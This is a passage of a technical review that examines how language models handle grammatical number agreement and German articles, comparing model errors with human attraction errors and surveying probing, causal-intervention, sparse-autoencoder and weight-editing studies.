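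The form of the subject matters as well. In a Slovak study of gender agreement, Badecker and Kuminiak found significant attraction only when both nouns had forms that could be either nominative or accusative, as in *pohár na mlieko* ("a glass for milk"). Slioussar and colleagues later found that the forms of both nouns also matter when people read Russian sentences.

Given these findings, the clearly dative distractor in the German test sentence *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen lacht* is probably one of the least misleading kinds for people. The stronger German BERT showed little attraction on such sentences, but that result doesn't show how it would handle *gegen die Demonstrationen*.

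Ambiguous case does not increase attraction in every language. In English, *Minimal Interference from Possessor Phrases in the Production of Subject-Verb Agreement* (Nicol, Barss and Barker, 2016) found fewer errors after "the statue in the elves' garden" than after "the statue in the elf's gardens". This fits the German result, because the possessive "elves'" can't be a subject. But experiments in Turkish and Armenian found no effect of ambiguous case, and in French ambiguous distractors led to fewer errors. The Armenian experiment used relative clauses instead of a noun inside the subject phrase, which Slioussar and colleagues suspect explains its result. Another proposal, still unconfirmed, is that speakers rely on case marking only in languages where it is a useful guide to the subject.

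### The same sentences in language models

Turk and Neu gave sentences from these human experiments to one small GPT-2-type model per language. They measured the surprisal of the wrong plural verb and calculated how much it changed when a plural distractor replaced a singular one:

Δ = surprisal after a plural distractor − surprisal after a singular distractor

A negative Δ means that the plural distractor made the wrong verb less surprising, which corresponds to attraction in people. If case affects models as it affects people, Δ should be more negative for ambiguous forms.

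| Language | Δ, ambiguous form | Δ, unambiguous form | Does ambiguity increase attraction in people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.01 | −0.54 | yes |
| German | −0.60 | −0.66 | yes |
| Russian | −0.54 | −0.04 | yes |
| Turkish | −0.59 | −0.69 | no |

(In Turkish, the ambiguous form is that of the subject, not the distractor.)

In their summary, Turk and Neu count German among the languages in which the model matches people, but their figures don't support this. The German model showed attraction, but practically the same amount with *die* as with *den*. The fuller statistical analysis, which also includes the correct verbs, gives an 82 percent probability that attraction is weaker with *den*, which is suggestive at best. Each German value has a standard error of more than 0.3, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

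The Turkish match is weak for the same reason. Its standard errors, 0.85 and 1.23, are larger than the effects, so the result is compatible with case having a large influence or none.

English shows the clearest difference, but case may not be the only cause. In "the elves' gardens", "gardens" comes right before the verb and is the main noun of its phrase, while "elves'" only modifies it. A model sensitive to either difference would produce the same pattern without using case.

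A genitive singular that looks like a nominative plural misleads people even more than a genitive plural does, but it made almost no difference to the Russian model which of the two preceded the verb. Turk and Neu suggest that models rely more on the surrounding words to work out which case an ambiguous form has. The preposition *dlja* ("for") requires the genitive, so a model that used it could rule out the nominative reading, and in that respect would be following the grammar more closely than people do. Turk and Neu note that Bazhukov and colleagues had also found only a partial match with human data in 2024.

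### Prepositional phrases and relative clauses

A model may match people on one kind of sentence and not on another. Von der Malsburg and Padó therefore tested eleven left-to-right transformers, with between about 120 million and 4 billion parameters, on two English constructions from reading experiments that Wagers and colleagues published in 2009:

- "The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed ..." (192 sentences, 46 readers)
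- "The marines who the officer want to promote ..." (384 sentences, 60 readers)

In the relative clause, the verb "want" should agree with "officer", and the distractor "marines" comes before both. For each construction, the study varied the number of the subject, the number of the distractor and the form of the verb, giving eight versions of every sentence. It then compared the models' surprisal at the verb with people's reading times.

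With prepositional phrases, the models matched people well. All eleven showed attraction when the subject was singular and the verb wrong, with an average drop in surprisal of 2.4 bits, which makes the wrong verb about five times as probable. With plural subjects, the drop was only about 0.4 bits, but it was significant in nine of the models, and reading experiments have not found this effect in people. This small mismatch may not mean much, since fatigue and distraction don't affect the models' results, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

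After a singular subject, "was" remained about 30 times as probable as "were" even with a plural distractor. An accuracy test would mark such an item correct, so a model can get every minimal pair right and still show attraction.

The models matched human speakers less well on relative clauses. Eight of the eleven models showed the human effect, but the three XGLM models did not. For ten models, the correct verb "want" was also less surprising in "The marine who the officers want to promote" than in "The marines who the officers want to promote". Attraction should have had the opposite effect, if any, because "marine" is singular and "want" is plural. This unexpected effect was 0.93 bits, as large as the models' attraction to the wrong verb. No model reproduced the full human pattern.

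Von der Malsburg and Padó conclude that current transformers do not explain how people process agreement. That seems right for the models they tested. Larger models might behave differently, but greater size may not help, since the two Gemma models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, deviated most from people. Earlier research, which guided their choice of models, also found that mid-sized models predict human reading times better than larger ones do.

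Even if models made exactly the same errors as people, that would not show why the models made them. People make attraction errors in writing, and some of these end up in training text. A model could learn from them that plural verbs sometimes follow "the key to the cabinets", without having anything like human memory. Von der Malsburg and Padó raised this possibility but did not search the training data for such errors.

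### People and BERT on meaningless sentences

Gulordava's LSTMs were less accurate on nonce sentences, but whether this counts against them depends on how well people do on such sentences. Lasri and colleagues tested people and BERT on nine English constructions from Marvin and Linzen's test, four of which have a noun between the subject and the verb. For each construction, they used 30 meaningful sentences and generated 30 meaningless ones, such as "The admissions sing".

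Lasri and colleagues showed native English speakers from the United States both versions of a sentence and had them choose the more acceptable one. Each participant judged 36 test pairs mixed with 64 unrelated ones. The researchers kept the answers of 270 people, after excluding those who scored at chance. BERT had to choose between the two forms of the hidden verb.

Both people and BERT generally did worse on meaningless sentences, especially when there was an attractor. So a model's lower score on these sentences is not in itself evidence that it lacks the agreement rule, since people who have the rule also do worse.

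Lasri and colleagues compared BERT's accuracy with people's across the nine constructions by calculating R², the share of the variation in one set of scores that the other accounts for. R² was 0.61 for meaningful sentences, 0.65 for meaningless ones, and 0.52 for the drop in accuracy between the two. The constructions that were hard for people thus tended to be hard for BERT. But each R² is based on only nine points, so one unusual construction could change it considerably. BERT's scores for meaningful sentences also come from Marvin and Linzen's whole collection, while people saw only a small selection from it.

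People's accuracy was similar across constructions, but BERT's varied a lot, and attractors in meaningless sentences generally hurt BERT's accuracy more than people's. People had more trouble than BERT with agreement inside a relative clause, as in "The author that the mechanics like smiles", where the tested verb "like" directly follows its subject. Lasri and colleagues suggest that people struggle with complex structure in general, while BERT relies more on nearby words. That would explain why BERT does well when the subject is next to the verb, even inside a relative clause.

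In 2018, Linzen and Leonard reported a similar difference for recurrent networks. The networks made more errors when there were additional attractors, but people did not.

### Nested clauses

In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty", the agreement between "man" and "holds" is nested inside the agreement between "keys" and "are".

*Mechanisms for handling nested dependencies in neural-network language models and humans* (Lakretz et al., 2021) compared an LSTM with people on Italian sentences in which one subject-verb pair is nested inside another. The participants had to detect agreement errors. The two error patterns were very similar overall, but they differed when other words separated the inner subject from its verb. People stayed above chance on these sentences, while the LSTM fell below it, systematically preferring the wrong verb form.

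Lakretz and colleagues repeated the test with transformers in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?* (2022). When the inner verb directly followed its subject, as in "The keys that the man holds are rusty", the transformers were almost perfect and did better than people. When a three-word phrase like "near the cabinets" separated the two, accuracy fell below chance. Lakretz and colleagues took this as evidence that syntactic processing is much more brittle in transformers than in people.

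In *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022), Lampinen objected to the comparison because the participants had received instructions and training before the test, while the models got each sentence without preparation. Lampinen added a short prompt with example sentences before each test sentence, which was far less material than the participants had received in training. With this prompt, Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, outperformed the participants. It also handled deeper nesting than the human experiment had included. A reanalysis of the human data suggested that people may not have been above chance on the hardest sentences at the start of the experiment.

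The examples in the prompt probably made an unusual construction easier for the model to expect, rather than teaching it a new pattern. A prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, and a few sentences are very little material from which to learn nested agreement. The model's success on deeper nesting also makes it less likely that it was copying a fixed sequence of singular and plural verbs from the examples. Chang and Bergen (2023), who reviewed more than 250 studies of English models in *Language Model Behavior*, conclude that agreement gets worse in complex or infrequent examples, and clauses like these are both complex and infrequent.

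The low scores of 2022 therefore show that the tested models made systematic errors without preparation, not that transformers are unable to handle nested agreement. A researcher who wants to know whether a model can handle the structure may use any prompt that brings the ability out without giving away the answer. Showing that a model processes sentences as people do requires giving both equivalent preparation and finding that their errors match as well as their average scores. By that standard, a model that outperforms people on nested clauses is also a poor match for them.

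Lampinen's reply doesn't apply to the LSTM, which was much smaller and had no comparable ability to learn from examples in a prompt. Later transformers do well on the simpler inner relation even without a prompt. In von der Malsburg and Padó's relative clauses, where the verb directly follows its subject, models with at most 4 billion parameters gave the correct form, on average, about 40 times the probability of the wrong one. Today's largest models are far more capable than Chinchilla and should handle the longer inner relation at least as well when given examples, but this is an expectation rather than a measured result.

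## How number agreement is carried inside the model

When a model gives *lacht* a higher probability than *lachen* after *Der Autor neben den Landstrichen*, the grammatical number of *Autor* has reached the place where the model predicts the verb, but the correct answer doesn't show how. The model might store "singular" at the subject and hold it until a verb arrives, or it might retrieve the number from the subject when it processes the last word before the verb. To find out, researchers examine the model's internal states, which are the lists of numbers it computes for each word in each layer.

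### Finding a feature and showing that the model uses it

A probe is a classifier trained on the model's internal states. If it can identify the subject's number in new sentences, the states contain that information. But they also contain traces of the word's spelling, meaning and frequency, and a probe can detect information that the rest of the model doesn't use. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) add in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* that a probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the states.

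An intervention is a more direct test. Researchers change a state and see whether the model's choice of verb changes as they predicted.

Giulianelli and colleagues did both in 2018 with the English LSTM that Gulordava's group had trained. Averaged over all positions, probes on the memory of the LSTM's upper layer read the right number 91 percent of the time in sentences where it chose the correct verb, and 65 percent of the time where it chose the wrong one. In the sentences with the wrong verb, the number information was often faulty at the subject, before any attractor had appeared. Probes trained at the subject worked poorly on later words, so the LSTM must encode number differently as the sentence goes on.

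The researchers then stopped the LSTM just after the subject, adjusted its state slightly to move the probe's output towards the correct number, and let it process the rest of the sentence. Accuracy rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent on real sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 percent on nonce sentences. The first gain is only three of 41 sentences, while the second is 18 of 369 and is better evidence. The result shows that the information the probe detected at the subject affects the choice of verb several words later. It doesn't show that the LSTM could have fixed its own errors, because the researchers used the correct number to make the adjustment.

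### Number units in an LSTM

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, looked for the parts of the same LSTM that carry number. It has 1,300 units, each of which holds one number of the internal state. They switched off one unit at a time by setting it to zero, then tested verb agreement. Two units stood out:

| Sentence beginning | Intact LSTM | Without unit 988 | Without unit 776 |
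|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the cars | 87.2% | 54.2% | little change |
| The boys near the car | 92.0% | little change | 48.0% |

Unit 988 carries grammatical number when the subject is singular, and unit 776 does so when it is plural. Switching off either unit made little difference in simple sentences such as "The boy greets the guy", where the network can rely on other units.

An LSTM's memory explains how one unit can hold a value across several words. At each word, the unit updates its memory *c* like this:

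new *c* = *f* × old *c* + *i* × candidate value

The forget gate *f* and the input gate *i* both lie between 0 and 1. At the subject, the number unit has a low *f* and a high *i*, so it drops its old value and stores the new one. At the following words, *f* is close to 1 and *i* is low, so "cars" hardly affects what the unit has stored.

Lakretz and colleagues traced the timing of these gates partly to another unit, number 1150. They found it by searching for units whose activity predicts how deeply each word is embedded in the sentence. Its activity rises at the subject, stays high until the main verb and then drops sharply, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. It also has unusually strong connections to both number units. While unit 1150 is active, these connections push *f* towards 1 and *i* towards 0, so the number units keep their value until its activity drops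 and they can accept a new one.

The network also has about ten short-range units that track the number of the most recent noun. The long-range units almost always stored the right number, even in sentences where the LSTM chose the wrong verb, so attraction errors may occur when the short-range units outweigh them. This would also explain why the LSTM in the later Italian study did so badly on the inner verb ("holds") of sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty". The long-range units are already storing the number of "keys", which leaves the number of "man" to the short-range units, and these switch to plural at "cabinets".

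### Separate patterns for adjacent and distant verbs

In a transformer, information passes from one word to another through a step in each layer called attention.

Finlayson and colleagues studied transformers by transplanting single values. Their models were GPT-2 in five sizes and two others, Transformer-XL and XLNet. For a sentence beginning such as "The mother behind the cars", they first recorded the internal states for "The mothers behind the cars". Then they ran the original sentence again but gave one unit the value it had in the plural version. If *r* is the probability of the wrong verb divided by that of the right one, the unit's effect is

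*r* (with the transplanted value) / *r* (original) − 1

An effect of zero means that the unit doesn't matter for the verb, and a large positive effect means that it carries number.

In GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, the effects followed two patterns. When the verb came directly after its subject, the effects grew steadily towards the last layers. When anything separated the two, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and vanished by the last. Whether any words came between subject and verb mattered more than how many. Finlayson and colleagues take the two patterns as a sign of two mechanisms, one for adjacent verbs and one for the rest. XLNet, which learns from sentences in many word orders, showed only one pattern.

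*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) extended the method to multilingual models and found that left-to-right models share agreement units across languages. Both studies looked at units individually, so they could miss a feature that a model spreads over many units. Changing any one of those units may have little effect, even though together they determine the verb's form.

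### Swapping number along a single direction

Distributed alignment search avoids this problem by searching for a direction, a weighted combination of all the numbers in a state. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues used it in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, published in August 2026. Their German sentences begin like this:

- *Der Mann neben dem Schrank* ("The man next to the cupboard"), followed by *ist* ("is")
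- *Die Männer neben dem Schrank* ("The men next to the cupboard"), followed by *sind* ("are")

To test whether a direction carries number, they give the model both sentences and choose a layer and a position, such as the subject. The singular sentence has the state *b* there and the plural sentence has the state *s*. The direction *a* is a list of weights, one for each number in the state, scaled to length 1. Multiplying a state by these weights and adding up the results gives a single value, *b·a* or *s·a*. The intervention replaces the first value with the second and leaves the rest of the state as it was:

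new *b* = *b* + (*s·a* − *b·a*) *a*

In a made-up example where each state has only two numbers, let *a* = (0.6, 0.8), *b* = (1, 2) and *s* = (3, −4). Then *b·a* = 2.2 and *s·a* = −1.4, a difference of −3.6. Adding −3.6 times *a* to *b* gives (−1.16, −0.88). This new state has the plural sentence's value of −1.4 along *a*, but still matches *b* at right angles to *a*. The states in a real model have thousands of numbers, so the intervention leaves nearly everything about the sentence unchanged.

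The model then continues processing from the altered state. If it now gives *sind* a higher probability than *ist* after *Der Mann neben dem Schrank*, the direction encodes number in a form that the model uses.

Nobody knows the right direction in advance, so training finds it by adjusting *a* to make the opposite verb as probable as possible after the swap. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for each language, layer and position, using 100 steps with four sentence pairs per step, and tested each direction on 100 new pairs. They used four left-to-right models, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters), Tiny Aya (3.4 billion) and two sizes of Llama 3.2 (1 billion and 3 billion). The number test covers 12 of the study's 15 languages, including German. The other three, Chinese, Japanese and Korean, appear only in a test of pronoun gender.

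### Does an English direction work in German?

The main experiment takes a direction trained in one language and uses it in another. A direction trained on "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet" might change the model's verb from *ist* to *sind* in the German sentence. In all four models, directions worked across languages far better than in the control tests, though usually less well than in the language they were trained in.

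Boguraev and colleagues ran three controls. The first kept the sentence beginnings but replaced the two verbs with unrelated words, such as *Hund* ("dog") and *geben* ("give"). A direction that carries number should not affect the choice between these words, and the effect was much smaller. The second used each direction on a different construction, for example a number direction on pronoun gender, and also found little effect. The third replaced *ist* and *sind* with *hat* and *haben* ("has", "have"), which were not used to train the direction. The swap still worked, as expected, so the direction was not specific to *ist* and *sind*.

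The experiment also shows where the number information is at each stage. The swap works at the subject in the early layers, at the preposition in the middle layers, and at the last word before the verb in the late layers. By then, the state at *Schrank* contains the number of *Mann* or *Männer* in a form that determines the verb, although *Schrank* itself is singular in both sentences. A probe that reads "plural" from the state at a singular noun is therefore not necessarily wrong.

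Directions transferred better between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues measured grammatical distance with a database of syntactic features and found that transfer tended to be weaker between more distant languages at all three positions. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. Transfer within a family was significantly stronger than transfer overall at the preposition in all four models, but at the subject in only two and at the second noun in only one. The amount of training text made little difference in mGPT, the only model where they could check this.

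They see the link with grammatical similarity as evidence against a simpler explanation, that the direction only connects translations such as "is" and *ist*. I don't think the link is strong enough evidence to reject that explanation.

The study's comparisons confirm that languages with similar grammar also tend to share related words and word pieces, so translations may connect more easily between them too. The test with *hat* and *haben* is better evidence.

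### Plural as the marked number

A model with a direction that can turn singular into plural could have a marker for each number or only one for plural. In November 2026, Solinsky and Pakhomov used sparse autoencoders to investigate this in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a list of thousands. Because only a few features are active at once (32 in most of this study), researchers can often tell what a feature stands for from the words that activate it.

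Most of the work concerns Pythia-70m, a small English model with 70 million parameters and six layers. The autoencoders captured 80 to 90 percent of the variation in nearly all of its states, but autoencoders fitted to an untrained copy of Pythia did about equally well. Good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the model uses the features, so Solinsky and Pakhomov relied on interventions instead.

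They compared sentence beginnings such as "The dog in the park" and "The dogs in the park" and kept the features whose values clearly differed between the two. Then they swapped the value of one feature at a time and measured the model's preference for singular over plural forms across 367 verbs. The strength of a feature is the share of the difference that the swap accounts for:

strength = (preference after the swap − preference before) / (preference in the other sentence − preference before)

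A strength of 1 means that changing this one feature has the same effect on the verb as changing the noun itself.

In Pythia, the features that mattered for agreement form a chain. Plural-noun features mark the subject, other features carry the information that the subject is plural to later words, and the last ones raise the probability of plural verbs. One of these plural-verb features also raises the probability of French *sont*, Portuguese *são* and Italian *hanno*, which is consistent with the transfer between languages in the previous study.

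Nearly all the noun features that affected the verb were active on plural nouns and inactive on singular ones. The same was true of the larger Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), where the search found only one feature for singular nouns. On the verb side, Pythia has a feature that favours singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses it. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that plural is marked and singular is the absence of that mark.

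If that is right, removing the plural mark should be enough to produce a singular verb. This table gives the strength of the most effective noun feature in each model:

| Model | Sentence beginning | Plural made singular | Singular made plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | The dogs in the park | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Pythia | The dogs that the woman sees | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 | The dogs in the park | 0.47 | 0.25 |
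| Gemma 2 | The dogs that the woman sees | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 | The dogs in the park | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 | The dogs that the woman sees | 0.46 | 0.69 |

Removing the mark worked better than adding it in Pythia and Gemma, but adding it worked better in Llama. The scarcity of singular features is more consistent across the three models, though it may partly reflect the method. Autoencoders discourage negative values and have a constant term, which could absorb the more common grammatical number and leave features only for the other.

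The 2019 LSTM, by contrast, had one unit for each number. GPT-2 seems to conflict with a singular default as well, because Finlayson and colleagues found that its preference for the correct verb was always stronger with plural subjects. They suggested that plural verbs might be the default, since English adds an ending to singular verbs ("laughs"). But a singular default could also produce this pattern if singular subjects left the default in place, while plural subjects actively suppressed singular verbs and promoted plural ones. Nobody has compared the two explanations in the same model.

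### Where attraction errors come from

If the subject is the last word before the verb, Pythia can use the number features already at that position. If the subject is further back, attention copies its number to the last word before the verb, either directly or through the word right after the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov found no copying through more than one intermediate word, even in sentences with eleven tokens before the verb.

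The two-step route is imprecise because, after a plural subject, it places a plural-verb feature on every word of a following relative clause. This feature helps the model choose the main verb but interferes with agreement inside the clause. In "The boys that the mother ...", the next verb should agree with "mother", but the feature from "boys" is still active. Removing it from the last word strengthened the preference for the singular verb and eliminated much of the attraction.

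The same route has a weaker effect when the first noun is singular, so the model makes more agreement errors with "The lawyers that the minister ..." than with "The lawyer that the ministers ...". People show a similar asymmetry.

### Shared units for different kinds of agreement

The studies so far concern agreement between verbs and their subjects. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, asked whether models use the same units for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" or "the girls saw themselves". They tested seven models, with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, on the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP. For each set, they picked the 1 percent of units whose activity differed most between the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

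The selection was stable. When they split a set in half and repeated the search, 63 to 95 percent of the units were the same, depending on the construction. They also set the chosen units to zero and tested each model on sentences they had not used in the search. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed randomly chosen units. The drop was 20.9 points for Gemma 3 but only 0.8 for DeepSeek, so the evidence that these units matter in DeepSeek is very weak.

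Different types of agreement shared 15 to 23 percent of their units on average, while agreement and other constructions shared 6 to 8 percent. Two random selections would share about 1 percent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with words that made the meaning odd but left the grammar intact. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent, just below the 15 percent minimum between types of agreement. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to anything unexpected, not specifically to agreement.

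The search also used the state at the end of the sentence, often after the error had occurred, so a unit that responds to an error there may not have carried the subject's number to the verb.

Kumon and Yanaka object in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* that the study did not verify the units' direct causal effect on behaviour. This is too strong for the study as a whole, since switching off the units did lower accuracy, but it is fair for the claim that different kinds of agreement share units. Each test removed the units for one construction and measured accuracy on that same construction. Showing that two kinds of agreement depend on shared units would require removing the units found with "these books" and checking whether accuracy on verb agreement falls.

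In Gemma 3, the agreement units for Russian overlapped with those for English by 10 percent, and the units for Chinese by 2 percent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues then used number agreement in MultiBLiMP to compare 57 languages for which they had complete grammatical descriptions, and found that languages with more similar syntax shared more units. Across all 90 languages with number pairs, the overlap ranged from 72 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech to zero for Tamil and Breton. These results agree with those from distributed alignment search, and the two methods are different enough that a flaw in one would probably not affect the other. However, similar languages also tend to have similar words, which might explain both sets of results.

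### How far the findings reach

The sentences in these experiments are short and follow a few patterns, because the methods need pairs that match word for word. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that natural sentences may behave differently. Their sentences also all begin with the subject, so the direction might carry the number of the first noun rather than the number of the subject. Testing *Die Vertreter sagten, dass der Mann neben dem Schrank* ("The representatives said that the man next to the cupboard") would settle this. If the direction carries the subject's number, a swap at *Mann* should change the verb and a swap at *Vertreter* should not.

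The models in these studies are small by current standards. The largest has 8 billion parameters, and the most detailed account is of one with 70 million. Larger models may be simpler to describe, though only two have been studied, too few to establish a trend. Pythia divides plural nouns among several features, including one mostly for people and organisations and another mostly for objects, whereas a single feature dominates in Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1. However, the quick search method that worked for Pythia missed important features in both larger models.

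Another weakness of sparse autoencoders is that two trained on the same data can learn different features, as other researchers have found. Boguraev and colleagues chose not to use them for this reason. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features in two, since certain pairs behaved almost identically. The individual features are therefore less trustworthy than the broader finding, supported by the other methods, that plural information at the subject controls the verb.

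### Sentence structure or a well-routed label?

The number feature is abstract, since it works in several languages and with new verbs, but it does not represent sentence structure. A model could label a noun "plural" and move that label to the verb without representing any phrases or clauses. Structure matters when the model has to determine which noun's label should reach which verb.

Unit 1150 in the LSTM is the best evidence that a model makes this decision based on sentence structure, because it keeps the number units closed until the main verb, even past the verb of a relative clause. In transformers, the decision depends on attention and is harder to observe. Solinsky and Pakhomov looked for the features that direct attention to the subject. They examined a part of Pythia that carries more than half of the plural signal from the subject to the last word. Removing one autoencoder feature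 at a time weakened this link by more than half in 11.0 percent of cases, compared with 11.6 percent for random directions. The features did no better than chance, so they learned nothing from the search about how the model picks out the subject.

These studies explain fairly well how transformers carry number to the verb, but much less well how they identify the noun it comes from. Transformers can't always be using the nearest noun or the first one, since they get many sentences right in which both rules fail. But Pythia spreads "plural" over a whole relative clause, which suggests that a model can often identify the right noun without routing number very precisely, at least in simple sentences.

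None of the studies isolates case, and none tests government, in which a verb or preposition determines the case of its noun. In the German sentences used for distributed alignment search, *dem Schrank* is always dative, so case never varies. The Russian material in Kryvosheieva and colleagues includes adjectives that must match their noun in case, but the published averages combine case agreement with number and gender agreement.

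The same method could test how models handle case. *Heute hilft der Lehrer dem Kind* means "Today the teacher helps the child", and *Heute sieht der Lehrer das Kind* means "Today the teacher sees the child". The verb determines whether the article is *dem* or *das*, but *der Lehrer* comes between the verb and the article. If swapping one direction at *Lehrer* changed the model's preference from *dem* to *das*, the model would be carrying the required case forward much as it carries number. Drechsel and colleagues studied German articles by examining changes to the model's weights instead of its internal states.

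## German articles and the question of rule or memorisation

A model that writes *der Autor* and *mit dem Kind* correctly may work out the gender and case first and then pick the matching article. Or it may have stored which articles tend to appear with which words and in which contexts. Drechsel and colleagues call the first the rule-encoding hypothesis and the second the memorisation hypothesis. Both predict high scores on ordinary sentences, so accuracy alone does little to distinguish them.

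A model has to memorise the gender of many nouns either way. The two hypotheses differ in what happens once it has the gender.

Syncretism, where one form serves several grammatical functions, offers a way to separate rule use from memorisation. The article *der* marks both the nominative masculine and the dative feminine, which differ in gender and case. Suppose a researcher changes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that it becomes more likely to write *die* instead of *der* before masculine subjects. If the model works with gender and case, the change should not affect *der* in *mit der Richterin* ("with the judge"). If the model mainly links word forms to contexts, the change may also make \**mit die Richterin* more likely.

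Drechsel and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In this table, the change replaces *der* with *die* in the nominative, which turns a masculine article into a feminine one:

| Gender and case | Correct article | Local rule | General rule | Spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine nominative | *der* | *die* rises | *die* rises | *die* rises |
| Masculine dative | *dem* | no change | *der* rises | no change |
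| Feminine dative | *der* | no change | no shift to *die* | *die* rises |

If the change follows a general rule, it makes all masculine articles more feminine, so *der* replaces *dem* in the dative. If the change is spillover, it affects *der* wherever the word occurs.

### How GRADIEND finds a change in the weights

The method is called GRADIEND, short for "gradient encoder decoder". Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, first used it to find and reduce gender, racial and religious bias in language models. It relies on gradients. A gradient is a list with one number for each weight, which shows how much the model's error on a prediction would grow if that weight increased slightly. For German articles, the method has five steps:

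1. The program hides the article in a sentence such as *Der Autor lacht* and computes two gradients, one with *der* as the right answer and one with *die*.
2. It subtracts the second gradient from the first. Moving the weights in the direction of this difference makes *der* less probable and *die* more probable.
3. An encoder compresses the gradient for the wrong article into a single number *h* between −1 and 1.
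4. A decoder expands *h* into a list with one number per weight. Training brings this list as close as possible to the difference from step 2.
5. After training, the researchers set *h* to 1 or −1 and add a small multiple of the decoder's output to the model's weights.

If *g* is the gradient for the wrong article, the formulas are

*h* = tanh(*w·g* + *b*)

update = *h* × *d* + *c*

new weights = old weights + α × update

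GRADIEND learns *w*, *b*, *d* and *c*, and the function tanh keeps *h* between −1 and 1. Because one number has to represent the changes in thousands of sentences, the decoder can keep only what those changes have in common.

The sentences come from German Wikipedia. A grammar program sorted them by the gender and case of their articles, giving 16,000 to 61,000 sentences for each of the twelve combinations. Drechsel and colleagues trained a separate encoder and decoder for each of 19 changes, such as between masculine and feminine nominatives. The training also included "do-not-change" examples from the other ten combinations. In these, the correct article served as both answers, so the difference was zero and the decoder had to learn to produce no update.

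A large enough change to the weights would damage the model's predictions in general, including its predictions of articles. The researchers therefore tested each change on news sentences without articles or third-person pronouns. They chose the α that most increased the new article's probability while keeping at least 99 percent of the model's original performance on these sentences.

### Spillover in six models

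Four of the six models are German and two are multilingual. This table shows how many percentage points the probability of *die* rose after the change from *der* to *die* in the nominative. In the three middle columns, *der* is the correct article.

| Model | Parameters | Masculine nominative | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive | Sentences without articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109 million | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
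| GermanGPT-2 | 124 million | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| EuroBERT | 212 million | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| GBERT | 336 million | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.1 billion | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 | 1.26 |
| LLaMA | 3.2 billion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In every model, *die* also became significantly more probable in the feminine dative, where the change should have no effect if the model follows a rule. Most of the shifts are below one percentage point because the researchers deliberately kept the changes small. With thousands of test sentences, even a shift of a hundredth of a point can be statistically significant, so the tiny shifts in four of the models are weak evidence about how those models normally choose articles.

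ModernGBERT provides the clearest evidence. A change learned only from feminine accusatives and datives raised *die* by 13.7 points in feminine datives and by 8.1 points in masculine nominatives. In EuroBERT, however, the effect of the nominative change was mostly limited to the contexts it was learned from. A single conclusion about all the models would therefore leave out large differences between them.

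Drechsel and colleagues describe the overall pattern across all twelve combinations as a mixture, which fits neither hypothesis exactly. Some effects follow the word form, and others follow the grammar. As an example of a grammatical effect, the opposite change, from *die* to *der* in the nominative, also made *des* more probable in masculine genitives, as expected under a general rule.

They also compared the changes themselves by taking the 1,000 weights that each one affected most and counting how many of these any two changes shared. For changes between the same two articles, the highest overlap in each group averaged between 75 and 90 percent across the models. It was 84 percent for *der* and *die*, although some of these changes concern gender and others case. In a control group of changes involving different pairs of articles, the average was 39 percent.

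### Would a rule leave the same traces?

A model that chooses articles by rule could still use the same weights to produce *der* whether it has worked out "masculine, nominative" or "feminine, dative". The easiest way to turn *der* into *die* in one of these contexts would then be to alter those shared weights, which would affect the other context too. Spillover and overlap would therefore appear even though the model had used gender and case to choose the article.

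The original version of GRADIEND can change weights tied to particular words, because it includes the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words. It leaves out the final layers that turn a model's internal state into word probabilities, but in a standard BERT model the embedding of *der* also helps determine how probable *der* is as a prediction.

The control group doesn't rule this out. Its four changes link the feminine and neuter accusative and dative, whose articles are *die*, *das*, *der* and *dem*. Any two of these changes share at most one article, while the changes within an article pair share both articles. If the most affected weights produce particular words, two changes that share both words should overlap more in those weights, whatever mechanism selects the word.

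The do-not-change examples include feminine datives with *der*, but they don't fully answer this objection, because they mainly restrict when the method produces an update, not what the update does. When the input comes from a feminine dative, training rewards an *h* near zero. It never tests how the update for masculine nominatives affects feminine datives. These examples are also easy to recognise, because the model usually gives the correct article a high probability and the gradient is therefore close to zero. GRADIEND could produce an *h* near zero for all of them and still learn an update that makes *der* less probable everywhere.

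In ModernGBERT, *die* rose by 1.3 points even in sentences without articles, which suggests that the update partly just promotes the word *die*. A useful control would apply the method to a small network that chooses articles from explicit gender and case labels. Any spillover there would come from the method or from shared output weights.

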